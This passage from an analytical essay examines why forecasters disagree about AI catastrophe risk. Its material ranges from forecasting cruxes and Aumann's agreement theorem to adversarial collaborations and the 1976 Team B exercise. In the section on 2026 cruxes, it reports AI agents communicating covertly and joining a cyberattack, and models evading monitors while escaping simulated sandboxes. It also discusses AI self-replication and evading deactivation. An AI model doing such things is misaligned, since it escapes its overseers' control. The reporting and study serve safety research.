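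The report gives a hypothetical example of such a crux. One person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would nearly end their disagreement. The real participants' median answers show that they disagreed about both how likely the events were and how high the risk would be given the outcome.

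| Question for 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / sceptics) | AI risk if yes | AI risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| AI's computing needs fall 100-fold within a month in a major field | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 23.1% / 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% | 17.8% / 0.12% |
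| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% would be inconsistent to give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%.

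Learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers would increase the disagreement for the median pair by about 10% on average. The concerned participants would become much less worried if those researchers did, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates. Both groups expected the answer to be no, which would make the concerned group more worried.

The institute asked about each crux separately, so several surprises together might narrow the gap by more than 5%. Better questions may also exist. But 2030 is only seven years after the study and 70 years before the date in the main question, so early answers may contain little information about the end of the century.

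### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

The strongest crux is still open. It resolves yes if METR or a project with similar aims concludes by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The models must show all three abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it.

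Findings from 2026 meet only part of that description. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Breaking into another organisation's systems is arguably a way of acquiring resources, but the attack does not show that the agents could copy themselves or survive an attempt to shut them down. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. These sandboxes did not closely simulate the real world, and evading a monitor does not show that a model could evade deactivation.

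With four years left, the sceptics' median of 1% now looks too low. The wording also allows a yes for a model with weak abilities, because the evaluators set their own standard for what counts as effective. Evading deactivation could mean that spare copies restart one another, or that a model breaks into secure computers and hides there, which is much harder. One sceptic warned in 2023 that models might only barely have the three abilities.

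Even a clear yes might not bring the two groups' estimates closer. Five concerned participants said it would raise their estimate by 5 to 20 percentage points, but one said it would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. This participant doubted anyone would test such a powerful system in the open, and thought a system that revealed these abilities without causing a disaster would probably be aligned.

The crux about mathematics has almost certainly resolved as yes. It covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize list, both of which include the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Under the study's rules, a panel from Open Philanthropy, the study's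 funder, would still have to agree that prompts to an AI system had produced the key pieces of the proof. The median sceptic had given a yes by 2030 a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant had given it 10%. But neither group thought they would learn much about the risk from the answer, so it should barely affect the gap between them.

The July attack also bears on the crux about power-seeking, since autonomous hacking is one of the behaviours that the study listed. A yes also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system, and the wording does not settle whether stopping the running agents would be enough. The other leading cruxes show less sign of a yes:

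- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues in December 2025, put the average gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. A 100-fold gain in a month would be far outside that trend, though it would have to happen in only one field.
- The sceptics' leading cruxes included an intergovernmental body for AI safety standards with the US and China as members. The two countries have agreed only to a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

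For the questions about changes of mind, somebody will have to ask the alignment researchers and the superforecasters again.

### A longer horizon and a broader set of harms

The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a set of severe outcomes: AI causing extinction, halving the human population, or reducing wellbeing in the median country to below 4 on a 10-point scale. (The median country scored about 5.7 when the study took place.)

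| When at least one severe outcome from AI occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of a severe outcome at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that different long-run expectations explain much of the disagreement.

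Broadening the set of harms reduced the ratio between the groups' estimates more than extending the time horizon did. Their final estimates for an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. For the broader category of severe outcomes by the same date, the factor was 4.6, and extending the horizon to a thousand years reduced it to 1.3. In percentage points, the broader category widened the gap for 2100 from about 20 to 27, and only the longer horizon narrowed it.

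The groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, an outcome some people could survive. The median probability was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. They differed most about an AI that deliberately causes extinction, to which the concerned group gave a 12% probability and the sceptics about 0.02%.

Both groups thought powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, was likely this century, with median probabilities of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen. In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would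 still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. These arguments concern the period after AI has become very capable, which may be why forecasts about AI progress before 2030 were such poor cruxes.

### Different standards of evidence

The groups also reasoned differently about the future in general. Sceptics tended to say that extinction would require a long chain of events, each of which might not happen, while concerned participants tended to say the same about survival. Sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes, and concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

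Apart from a question about economic growth by 2070, the most informative question for each group was whether experts like themselves would change their minds. Learning whether superforecasters had become more worried was worth 1.15% of the maximum to the median sceptic and 0.43% to the median concerned participant. Learning whether alignment researchers had changed their minds was worth 2.43% to the concerned group and nothing to the median sceptic. Participants may have been deferring to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence.

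The concerned group's trust in long theoretical arguments may be the kind of unmeasured trait that can make selection look like socialisation, but the study can't show whether that trust came before the concern. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this trust isn't a difference in worldview unless the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue from theory, because the historical record is evidence against the prediction.

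### How the institute chose the participants

The institute chose people for their estimates, so the design produced the gap between the groups. The sceptics had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had written good explanations. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the institute wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The summary describes this group as domain experts referred by the funder's staff and the broader effective altruism community.

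This way of recruiting does not correct for selection in who gives estimates. The concerned group's median started at 25%, far above the 3% that the median AI expert in the XPT gave for extinction, even though many of the XPT's experts already had ties to risk-focused organisations. Averaging the two groups' estimates would be meaningless, because the result would depend on the decision to recruit 11 people for each group.

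The design does more to address socialisation, since it exposes people to opponents they might not otherwise meet. If the concerned participants held high estimates only because they had never heard good objections, their estimates should have fallen during the study. They mostly did not fall, though eight weeks may be too short to undo the influence of years in a community. The exposure was also uneven, because the sceptics had extra reading and meetings with experts on the concerned side, and the report mentions no equivalent for the concerned group. The study was therefore a better test of whether sceptics could be persuaded than of whether concerned people could be reassured.

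The study can show which arguments mattered to its 22 participants and that long, well-organised discussion can leave a disagreement almost intact, but the sample is too small to show how common that result would be. None of the 11 sceptics finished above 2%. Even if a quarter of similar sceptics could be persuaded to go higher, a random group of 11 would include none of them about 4% of the time. The study also had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without taking part.

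The rankings of most cruxes are also uncertain. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the same answers, only a few questions reliably stayed near the top. The conditional forecasts were also unstable. The median concerned participant said in a quick answer that two escalating AI disasters by 2030 would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers or the public were paying more attention. People may therefore be poor at predicting how they will respond to evidence.

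### Collaborations on other risks

Nobody appears to have published a similar collaboration on nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* page mentions adversarial collaboration only for debates about AI. For bioweapons and nuclear risk, it describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters.

Experience in other sciences suggests that modest shifts in belief are normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars were asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, about 34% described a shift, 24% described none, and about 41% said it was complicated. Those collaborations could usually produce new data, whereas the participants in the AI study had to wait until 2030 for most of their answers. Asking the same 22 people again in 2030 would show whether they respond to the cruxes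 as they predicted.

Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether the AI debate is unusual, and a collaboration on nuclear war would help to answer that question. The initial disagreement would be smaller, since the estimates of the median nuclear expert and the median superforecaster in the institute's 2024 study differed by a factor of five. Participants could also examine records of past crises and false alarms, which have no close equivalent in the debate about superhuman AI. If they still failed to converge, a lack of precedents could not fully explain such disagreements.

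## Why do opposing forecasters not converge, and does any form of exchange help?

Forecasters who disagree about catastrophe seem to start from different assumptions about how the world works, and discussion rarely changes those assumptions. Exchange has helped more in other subjects, mostly where an experiment or an outcome could show who was right. Yet according to a mathematical argument, honest, rational people should be able to reach agreement just by sharing their estimates. Asking which of the argument's conditions fails helps explain why so few people changed their minds in the XPT and the 22-person study.

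### When rational people must agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must give an event the same probability if they meet three conditions. They update by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a probability. They share a prior, meaning that they would give the same probabilities if neither had any private evidence. And their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

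To prove this, let *M* be the narrowest description of the situation that is common knowledge between Ana and Ben. Ana's estimate, *a*, is common knowledge, so it must be the same for anything she might have observed within *M*. Her estimate averaged over those observations is the probability of the event given *M*, so that probability is also *a*. By the same reasoning, the probability given *M* under Ben's prior is his estimate, *b*. Ana and Ben have the same prior, so *a* equals *b*.

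Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that if two such people take turns announcing their estimates and updating on what they hear, they agree after a finite number of rounds, provided that each could have observed only finitely many things.

Suppose there are nine equally likely scenarios, and a catastrophe happens in scenarios 3 and 4. Ana's evidence tells her whether the true scenario is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben's tells him whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. Each knows which scenarios the other can tell apart. The true scenario is 1.

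1. Ana knows it is in 1–3 and says 1/3. Ben learns that it is not in 7–9, where she would have said 0. He already knew that, so he says 1/2.
2. Ana learns that it is not in 5–9, where Ben would have said 0. She already knew that too, and repeats 1/3.
3. In scenario 4, Ana would by now have worked out the answer and said 100%. Because she did not, Ben can rule out scenario 4. That leaves him with 1–3, and he says 1/3.

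They now agree, although neither described any evidence. Ben changed his estimate because Ana did not change hers.

### Which condition fails

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* mentions doubts about whether Aumann's result applies to real disagreements, especially because it assumes identical priors. If people's priors differ, they can share all their evidence and still disagree widely. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by a factor that depends on the evidence. Suppose one person puts a risk at 20% and another at 0.1%, and both accept new evidence that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. They move to 71% and 1%, and their odds still differ by a factor of about 250.

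Differences in priors matter for estimator selection because people who enter a field because of their priors will differ from outsiders in a way that shared evidence cannot remove. There were some signs of different priors in the 22-person study. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out.

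A shared prior also requires people to agree on what each possible observation would mean, and the participants did not. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would raise the risk of an AI catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four expected no effect. Some saw it as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. The concerned group split six to five, so seeing such growth could move its members further apart.

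Distrust would break another of the theorem's conditions, that each person knows the other is rational. A forecaster who thinks the other side reasons badly has little reason to treat its estimates as evidence. Open distrust was uncommon in the study. Three concerned participants and one sceptic said they were dissatisfied with the other group. But people can respect their opponents and still doubt the kind of argument those opponents rely on.

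Finally, some arguments may be too long to pass on. Ben could interpret Ana's 1/3 only because he knew exactly what she might have observed. Nobody knows that about someone who has read about AI for ten years, so when that person says 25%, a listener cannot tell how much of the number comes from evidence rather than from the person's initial belief.

### Four explanations for the stalemate

After the XPT, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had not properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, could not make up for this. The Harvard book talk described earlier gives this some support, because newcomers changed their estimates and self-described experts mostly did not. Kestin and Soares also found that people's average confidence in their estimates rose during the evening, most among those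 who had known little. But too little engagement cannot explain the result of the 22-person study, in which the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and hardly changed their estimate. Engagement probably matters most for people who are new to the subject.

The explanation that the two groups apply different standards to arguments with many steps fits the evidence better. Sceptics in that study tended to see extinction as the end of a long chain of events, while concerned participants saw survival that way. To take invented numbers, if extinction requires ten steps and each has an even chance, its probability is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. If survival requires humanity to clear ten hurdles, with a 97% chance at each, the probability of failing is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. These are close to the two groups' starting medians. Someone can therefore accept every argument from the other side and still keep a very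 different estimate, because the estimate depends mostly on which outcome they think needs the long chain.

*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of conversations about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, traced the disagreement about existential risk to beliefs about cause and effect, in particular whether complex systems behave as designed or develop in ways nobody planned. It found no significant disagreement about moral values. The researchers used several language models to break the speakers' reasoning into premises. Podcast guests are a selected group, though, and the premises people state in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

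Group identity could also stop people from changing their views, and some XPT participants suspected that it had. Evidence from other topics is mixed. In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its view than people who believed it was human. Their odds of greater agreement were 37% higher (confidence interval 3% to 83%). But this was a correlation, and people may have decided that an opponent was an AI because they had come to agree with it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* found that persuasion did not depend on people knowing they were talking to a machine. Neither experiment tested opponents from a rival camp of forecasters.

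The remaining explanation is that forecasters defer to their peers. This would fit the finding from the 22-person study that, for each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether experts like themselves changed their minds. If everyone waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, an exchange between individuals will change little. A researcher could separate deference from a sensible response to new evidence by telling some participants only that their peers had changed their estimates, and giving others the peers' reasons as well.

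### What exchange has achieved in other subjects

Teamwork improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters. *Compromising improves forecasting* reports that the project entered a US intelligence agency's tournament in 2011 with about 1,600 participants, who each forecast at least 25 geopolitical questions. The researchers assigned people to different forms of training and teamwork. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that forecasters in teams were on average 23% more accurate than those working alone in the first year. But many of the questions resolved within months, so team members could learn whose judgement to trust, and the organisers had not divided them into opposing camps.

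Discussion among like-minded people can push opposing groups further apart. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had about 60 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in ten small groups, each drawn from one city. Afterwards the Boulder residents were on average more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even in their anonymous answers, so the gap between the cities had grown. Members of the same group also disagreed less than before. Views in a community that forms around a risk could likewise become more extreme and more uniform.

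A mediator may reduce this danger. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a language model trained to draft statements for small British groups discussing subjects such as Brexit and immigration, and to revise them after participants ranked and criticised the drafts. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned using AI can help groups find common ground*, people preferred the model's statements to human-written ones in 56% of cases. The groups also ended up less divided. This result may not carry over to forecasters, who have to agree on a number rather than on a statement that people can endorse for different reasons.

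Adversarial collaborations between scientists can usually test a disagreement directly, yet the losing side rarely concedes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars from 13 projects. None said the results had favoured their opponent's position over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed position enough. The researchers knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted complete defeat. One arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought no result so far had warranted it, because both sides had usually exaggerated. All 29 scholars came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably misses the worst experiences.

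In the best-known case in consciousness science, the Cogitate Consortium tested two leading theories, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, using predictions their supporters had agreed on in advance. The results, published in 2025, included brain recordings from 256 people that contradicted important predictions of both theories. Supporters of each theory went on defending it.

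People can accept the same numbers and still disagree about what they mean, as *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) shows. Researchers with opposing views examined whether conservatives, or people at both political extremes, are less willing to change their minds. They listed 44 ways to measure rigidity but all accepted only one, which was how far people change a belief after seeing evidence. Across two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. A researcher who had not led work favouring any of the positions analysed the data.

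Conservatives moved 17.7 points towards the evidence in the first study and 12.8 in the second, while liberals moved 20.4 and 14.7. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less than moderates. The researchers agreed on the size and direction of these effects, but they had deliberately not decided beforehand how large an effect would have to be to matter. Bowes and colleagues accept that some scholars will see reasonably strong support for the claim that conservatives are more rigid, while others will see similar support for the claim that the two sides are alike. Setting a threshold in advance might have resolved more of this disagreement.

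*Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), a blog post, argues that the few existing adversarial collaborations have not overcome human biases and often end with the participants agreeing only that more research is needed.

The two sides did move closer in a dispute about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Mellers and colleagues used language models to extract the competing claims and propose experiments, which the researchers then refined. People did overestimate the share, especially when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority in their own community. After both sides saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The study had no comparison without AI, so the models may not have caused the convergence. The researchers could also test their disagreement with an experiment during the project, which forecasters of extinction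 cannot do.

### Two more attempts on AI

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. METR asked the participants how their forecasts would change if AI reached certain milestones, but they did not debate one another. The main question was whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029, so that two years would bring as much relative growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

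| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme social outcomes | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

The milestone closed most of the gap on acceleration, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their estimates. But even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration, they stayed far apart on extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The assumption raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, as expected if they interpret evidence similarly but start from different priors. Experts also generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this, so the groups were partly imagining different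 futures. The medians are fragile because there were 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

The other attempt involved the people behind two widely read publications from April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay arguing that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, objected to six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without aligning it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the same writers as the essay, explained why a middle ground was hard to find.

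That July, three people involved in the debate spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The resulting article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists 11 points of agreement. One is that AI might soon match experts on most existing benchmarks and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. The two sides still disagreed "wildly" about the long run, much like the participants in the 22-person study. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI 2027* team thought that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

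### Agreement without accuracy

In the common-ground statement, both sides also agreed that such AI would probably not arrive before 2029. This agreement was fragile, which makes it a weaker reason to trust the forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect such AI any time soon, while the three *AI 2027* forecasters agreed "only barely". Their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. When they published their scenario in April, their earliest median was 2028, so one of them would probably have rejected the same forecast seven months before.

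Even ideal reasoners can agree on a poor estimate. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, Ana sees one and Ben sees the other, and each estimates the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, and repeating their estimates won't change that, because neither can infer from the other's estimate what the other saw. If they told each other what they saw, they would know the answer. Forecasters who exchange only numbers can miss information in the same way.

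Agreement can also hide estimator selection. In the earlier example of a field of 1,000 people, the 39 members of the risk community had a mean estimate of 15.6%, compared with 2.9% for the whole field. If all 39 talked until they adopted their average of 15.6%, the estimate would look more reliable and the nine members who had said 1% would no longer stand out, but the group would be as unrepresentative as before. Convergence across the rounds of a Delphi study can mislead in the same way.

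An exchange can still be useful if it shows where people disagree. In the METR pilot, a single milestone would bring the two groups close together on whether a sudden acceleration will happen, which suggests that further research should focus on what an acceleration would do to society. Some disagreements also matter less for decisions than for forecasts. Kapoor and colleagues all supported independent audits of AI developers and stronger protection for whistleblowers. One sceptic in the 22-person study argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

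## What did the Team B exercise show about setting rival analysts against each other?

Rival analysts can expose weak assumptions in an official estimate. But if the organisers choose them for the view they already hold, their conclusion is almost no evidence for that view. In the Team B exercise of 1976, the CIA gave outside experts the secret evidence its own analysts used to judge Soviet nuclear forces. The outsiders had good reason to criticise earlier estimates, and some of their criticisms improved later ones. But most of their claims about Soviet weapons that can now be checked were exaggerated. Unlike the participants in an adversarial collaboration, the two sides had not agreed on how to test their competing claims.

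### Why the CIA accepted a rival assessment

US intelligence agencies jointly write National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), and in the 1970s they wrote one each year on Soviet strategic nuclear forces. Critics of these estimates had a reasonable argument, because in the mid-1960s the agencies doubted that the Soviet Union even wanted to match the United States in intercontinental missiles, and they did not forecast until 1968 that it would soon have more launchers. But according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the 1967 estimate already projected far more of these missiles by the mid-1970s than the 1966 estimate had.

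In 1976 the CIA also doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending. Its count of Soviet weapons did not change, although the revision looked like another failure to see the threat. According to a note in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told President Ford that the CIA had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that "it makes no difference in their force strength".

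The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers and other prominent outsiders, proposed a competing analysis in August 1975. William Colby, then head of the CIA, resisted. Richard Pipes, the historian who later led the best-known rival panel, writes in *Team B* (1986) that Colby offered an internal review of the agency's record instead. Pipes quotes a board official who said the review was so damning that Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, could not refuse the experiment. Bush approved it on 26 May 1976 with the words "let her fly!! OK".

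The board's chairman set out the rules in a letter to Bush (Cherne, *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*):

1. The intelligence agencies would write that year's NIE as usual. Its authors became the "A Team".
2. Three "B Teams" would each study one issue, using all the information the A Team had and working separately to the same deadline. Bush's staff settled on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, defence against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic objectives.
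3. The two sides would exchange drafts and meet to defend their use of the evidence, without seeking a compromise. Each could then revise its draft and comment on the other's.
4. Selected officials would receive the B Teams' reports in a separate volume, alongside the A Team's analysis of the same subjects. A panel of senior users of intelligence would then review the experiment.

These rules required B Team members to have expertise, a security clearance and no part in writing the NIE, but did not require them to think the NIE was too optimistic.

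### How Pipes's panel was chosen

Bush picked Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, after two other candidates were unavailable. Pipes asked whether his panel should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. Officials told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate. He chose two people from a CIA list of mostly military officers and defence scientists, then proposed nine others, and the agency accepted seven of them.

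One of the seven, Daniel Graham, had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had consistently taken a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA. Another, Paul Nitze, was helping to found the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned against what it saw as American military decline. The panel's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more sombre view than the intelligence community's consensus.

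Accounts differ on who drove this choice. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that members of the advisory board actively helped select the teams. Pipes insisted that he had never met any of the board members beforehand and had chosen his colleagues himself. Estimator selection would be equally strong in either case.

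### The meeting and the revised estimate

The objectives panel had twelve weeks, which its members admitted was too short. The two sides met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. The agency sent junior analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to face generals, professors and a former deputy secretary of defense. Pipes recalls that one of the analysts fell silent at the first question. The Senate committee criticised the agencies for this mismatch. Because the sides were so uneven, the meeting is a poor guide to which had the better evidence.

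Accounts of what happened next conflict. Pipes says that when the teams briefed the advisory board on 2 December, the A Team's estimate agreed with his panel's "in all essential points". Howard Stoertz, who had led the A Team, replied in a letter to the magazine that published Pipes's article. He wrote that concern in the estimates had been growing for several years as evidence of the Soviet build-up accumulated, and that the final version addressed some valid points from all three B Teams but did not simply adopt their views.

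The Senate committee also rejected a newspaper's claim that the challenge had turned the NIE around "180 degrees". Pipes's panel quoted a question in the 1975 estimate about whether Soviet leaders wanted some form of nuclear superiority, so the NIE had started to change before the panel existed.

A change in format is easier to document. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, Bush told readers that work on the 1976 NIE had revealed a wide range of views about Soviet objectives, on which there was "very little hard evidence". The broader estimate he was sending them set out two lines of argument without resolving the dispute. According to Pipes, earlier estimates had mostly confined this disagreement to footnotes.

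### How the claims held up

The panel mainly accused CIA analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Americans generally saw such a war as mutual suicide, so the analysts read Soviet weapons as a deterrent. Pipes and his colleagues concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. They supported this with claims about particular weapons, and later evidence can test some of those claims. The journalist Fareed Zakaria has compared their forecast for the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, with the number in service. For missile accuracy, the best check is Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), which draws on Soviet documents.

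| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 in 1984 |
| Missile accuracy | The NIEs had underestimated Soviet progress | US estimates overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, according to Podvig |
| Civil defence | On current trends, the Soviet Union would be able to keep its losses in a nuclear war acceptable | Untested, because no war took place |
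| Directed-energy weapons | Soviet work on lasers and particle beams for missile defence was so large that it was hard to overestimate | The Soviet Union never fielded such a defence |
| Finding submarines without sonar | Some systems might already be in use, with more to follow | The NIE's forecast that the Soviet Union had little chance of tracking US missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years appears to have held |
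| Economic strain | Civilian needs had not limited strategic forces and were unlikely to | The CIA concluded in 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976 |

The argument about submarines shows how the panel could go wrong. Its members knew that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on new ways to detect submarines, and they found it hard to understand why no working system had appeared. They wrote that the Soviet navy might already have deployed such systems in secret. Failed research would explain their apparent absence at least as well. The panel made its suspicion very hard to disprove by treating the lack of evidence as a possible sign of success.

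Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the late 1970s, examined Team B's specific allegations about weapons and judged that "they were all wrong". Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat, concluded in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in the CIA's retrospective on its Soviet analysis, that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. He also found that its mistaken corrections to the official estimates always made the threat look bigger. Ordinary imprecision would have produced errors in both directions. A panel chosen for its pessimism would be expected to overstate the threat consistently, though reliance on the same misleading evidence could also produce one-sided errors.

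Both critics had worked on arms control and were not neutral either. Their verdicts are also too sweeping if they cover the panel's complaints about past estimates, since the NIEs of the 1960s did forecast too few Soviet missiles. But those estimates were not always too low. Pipes's panel noted that the NIEs had predicted new medium-range missiles would arrive sooner than they did.

### The case for Team B

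Pipes argued that critics attacked the panel's motives because they did not want to discuss its conclusions. He wrote that a factual claim is true or false whoever makes it, and that nobody accuses a doctor who diagnoses a fatal illness of wishing the patient harm. He could not find a single article in his collection of newspaper coverage that addressed whether the Soviet Union was seeking nuclear superiority.

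Two senators on the committee defended the exercise in separate statements. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had reviewed the procedure but refused to say whose estimates were correct, even though accuracy matters most in an estimate. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose challengers who disagreed with the official view. He pointed out that a similar exercise in 1962 would have used people who doubted the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles.

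Moynihan's example is a good argument for having challengers, but it also shows how hard it is to choose them. Organisers have to guess whether the official estimate is too high or too low. In 1976 they had a record of underestimates to guide them, but the agencies had already begun to correct for it, and challengers who pushed the estimates up further could make them too high.

The panel's best contribution was to insist that analysts read what Soviet officers wrote for one another. Stoertz agreed that later estimates were better than his own, partly because analysts focused more on Soviet military doctrine, and he gave the B Teams some of the credit. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) goes further, crediting the panel with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and arguing that US analysts still make some of the mistakes the panel identified.

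Pipes also thought that President Carter's 1980 nuclear strategy, which targeted Soviet political and military sites more than cities, vindicated the panel. But this change in American policy shows that officials had come to share some of the panel's beliefs, which is weaker evidence than a Soviet document would be.

The political scientist Richard Betts has offered a way to reconcile the two sides. Soviet doctrine for fighting a nuclear war was clearly offensive, which hardly anybody disputed. Whether Soviet leaders were willing to start or risk such a war was a separate question, and many signs suggested they wanted to avoid one at almost any cost. Pipes's panel was largely right about the doctrine but inferred political aims from it. Those aims matter more for estimating the probability of nuclear war.

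### Team B as a study design

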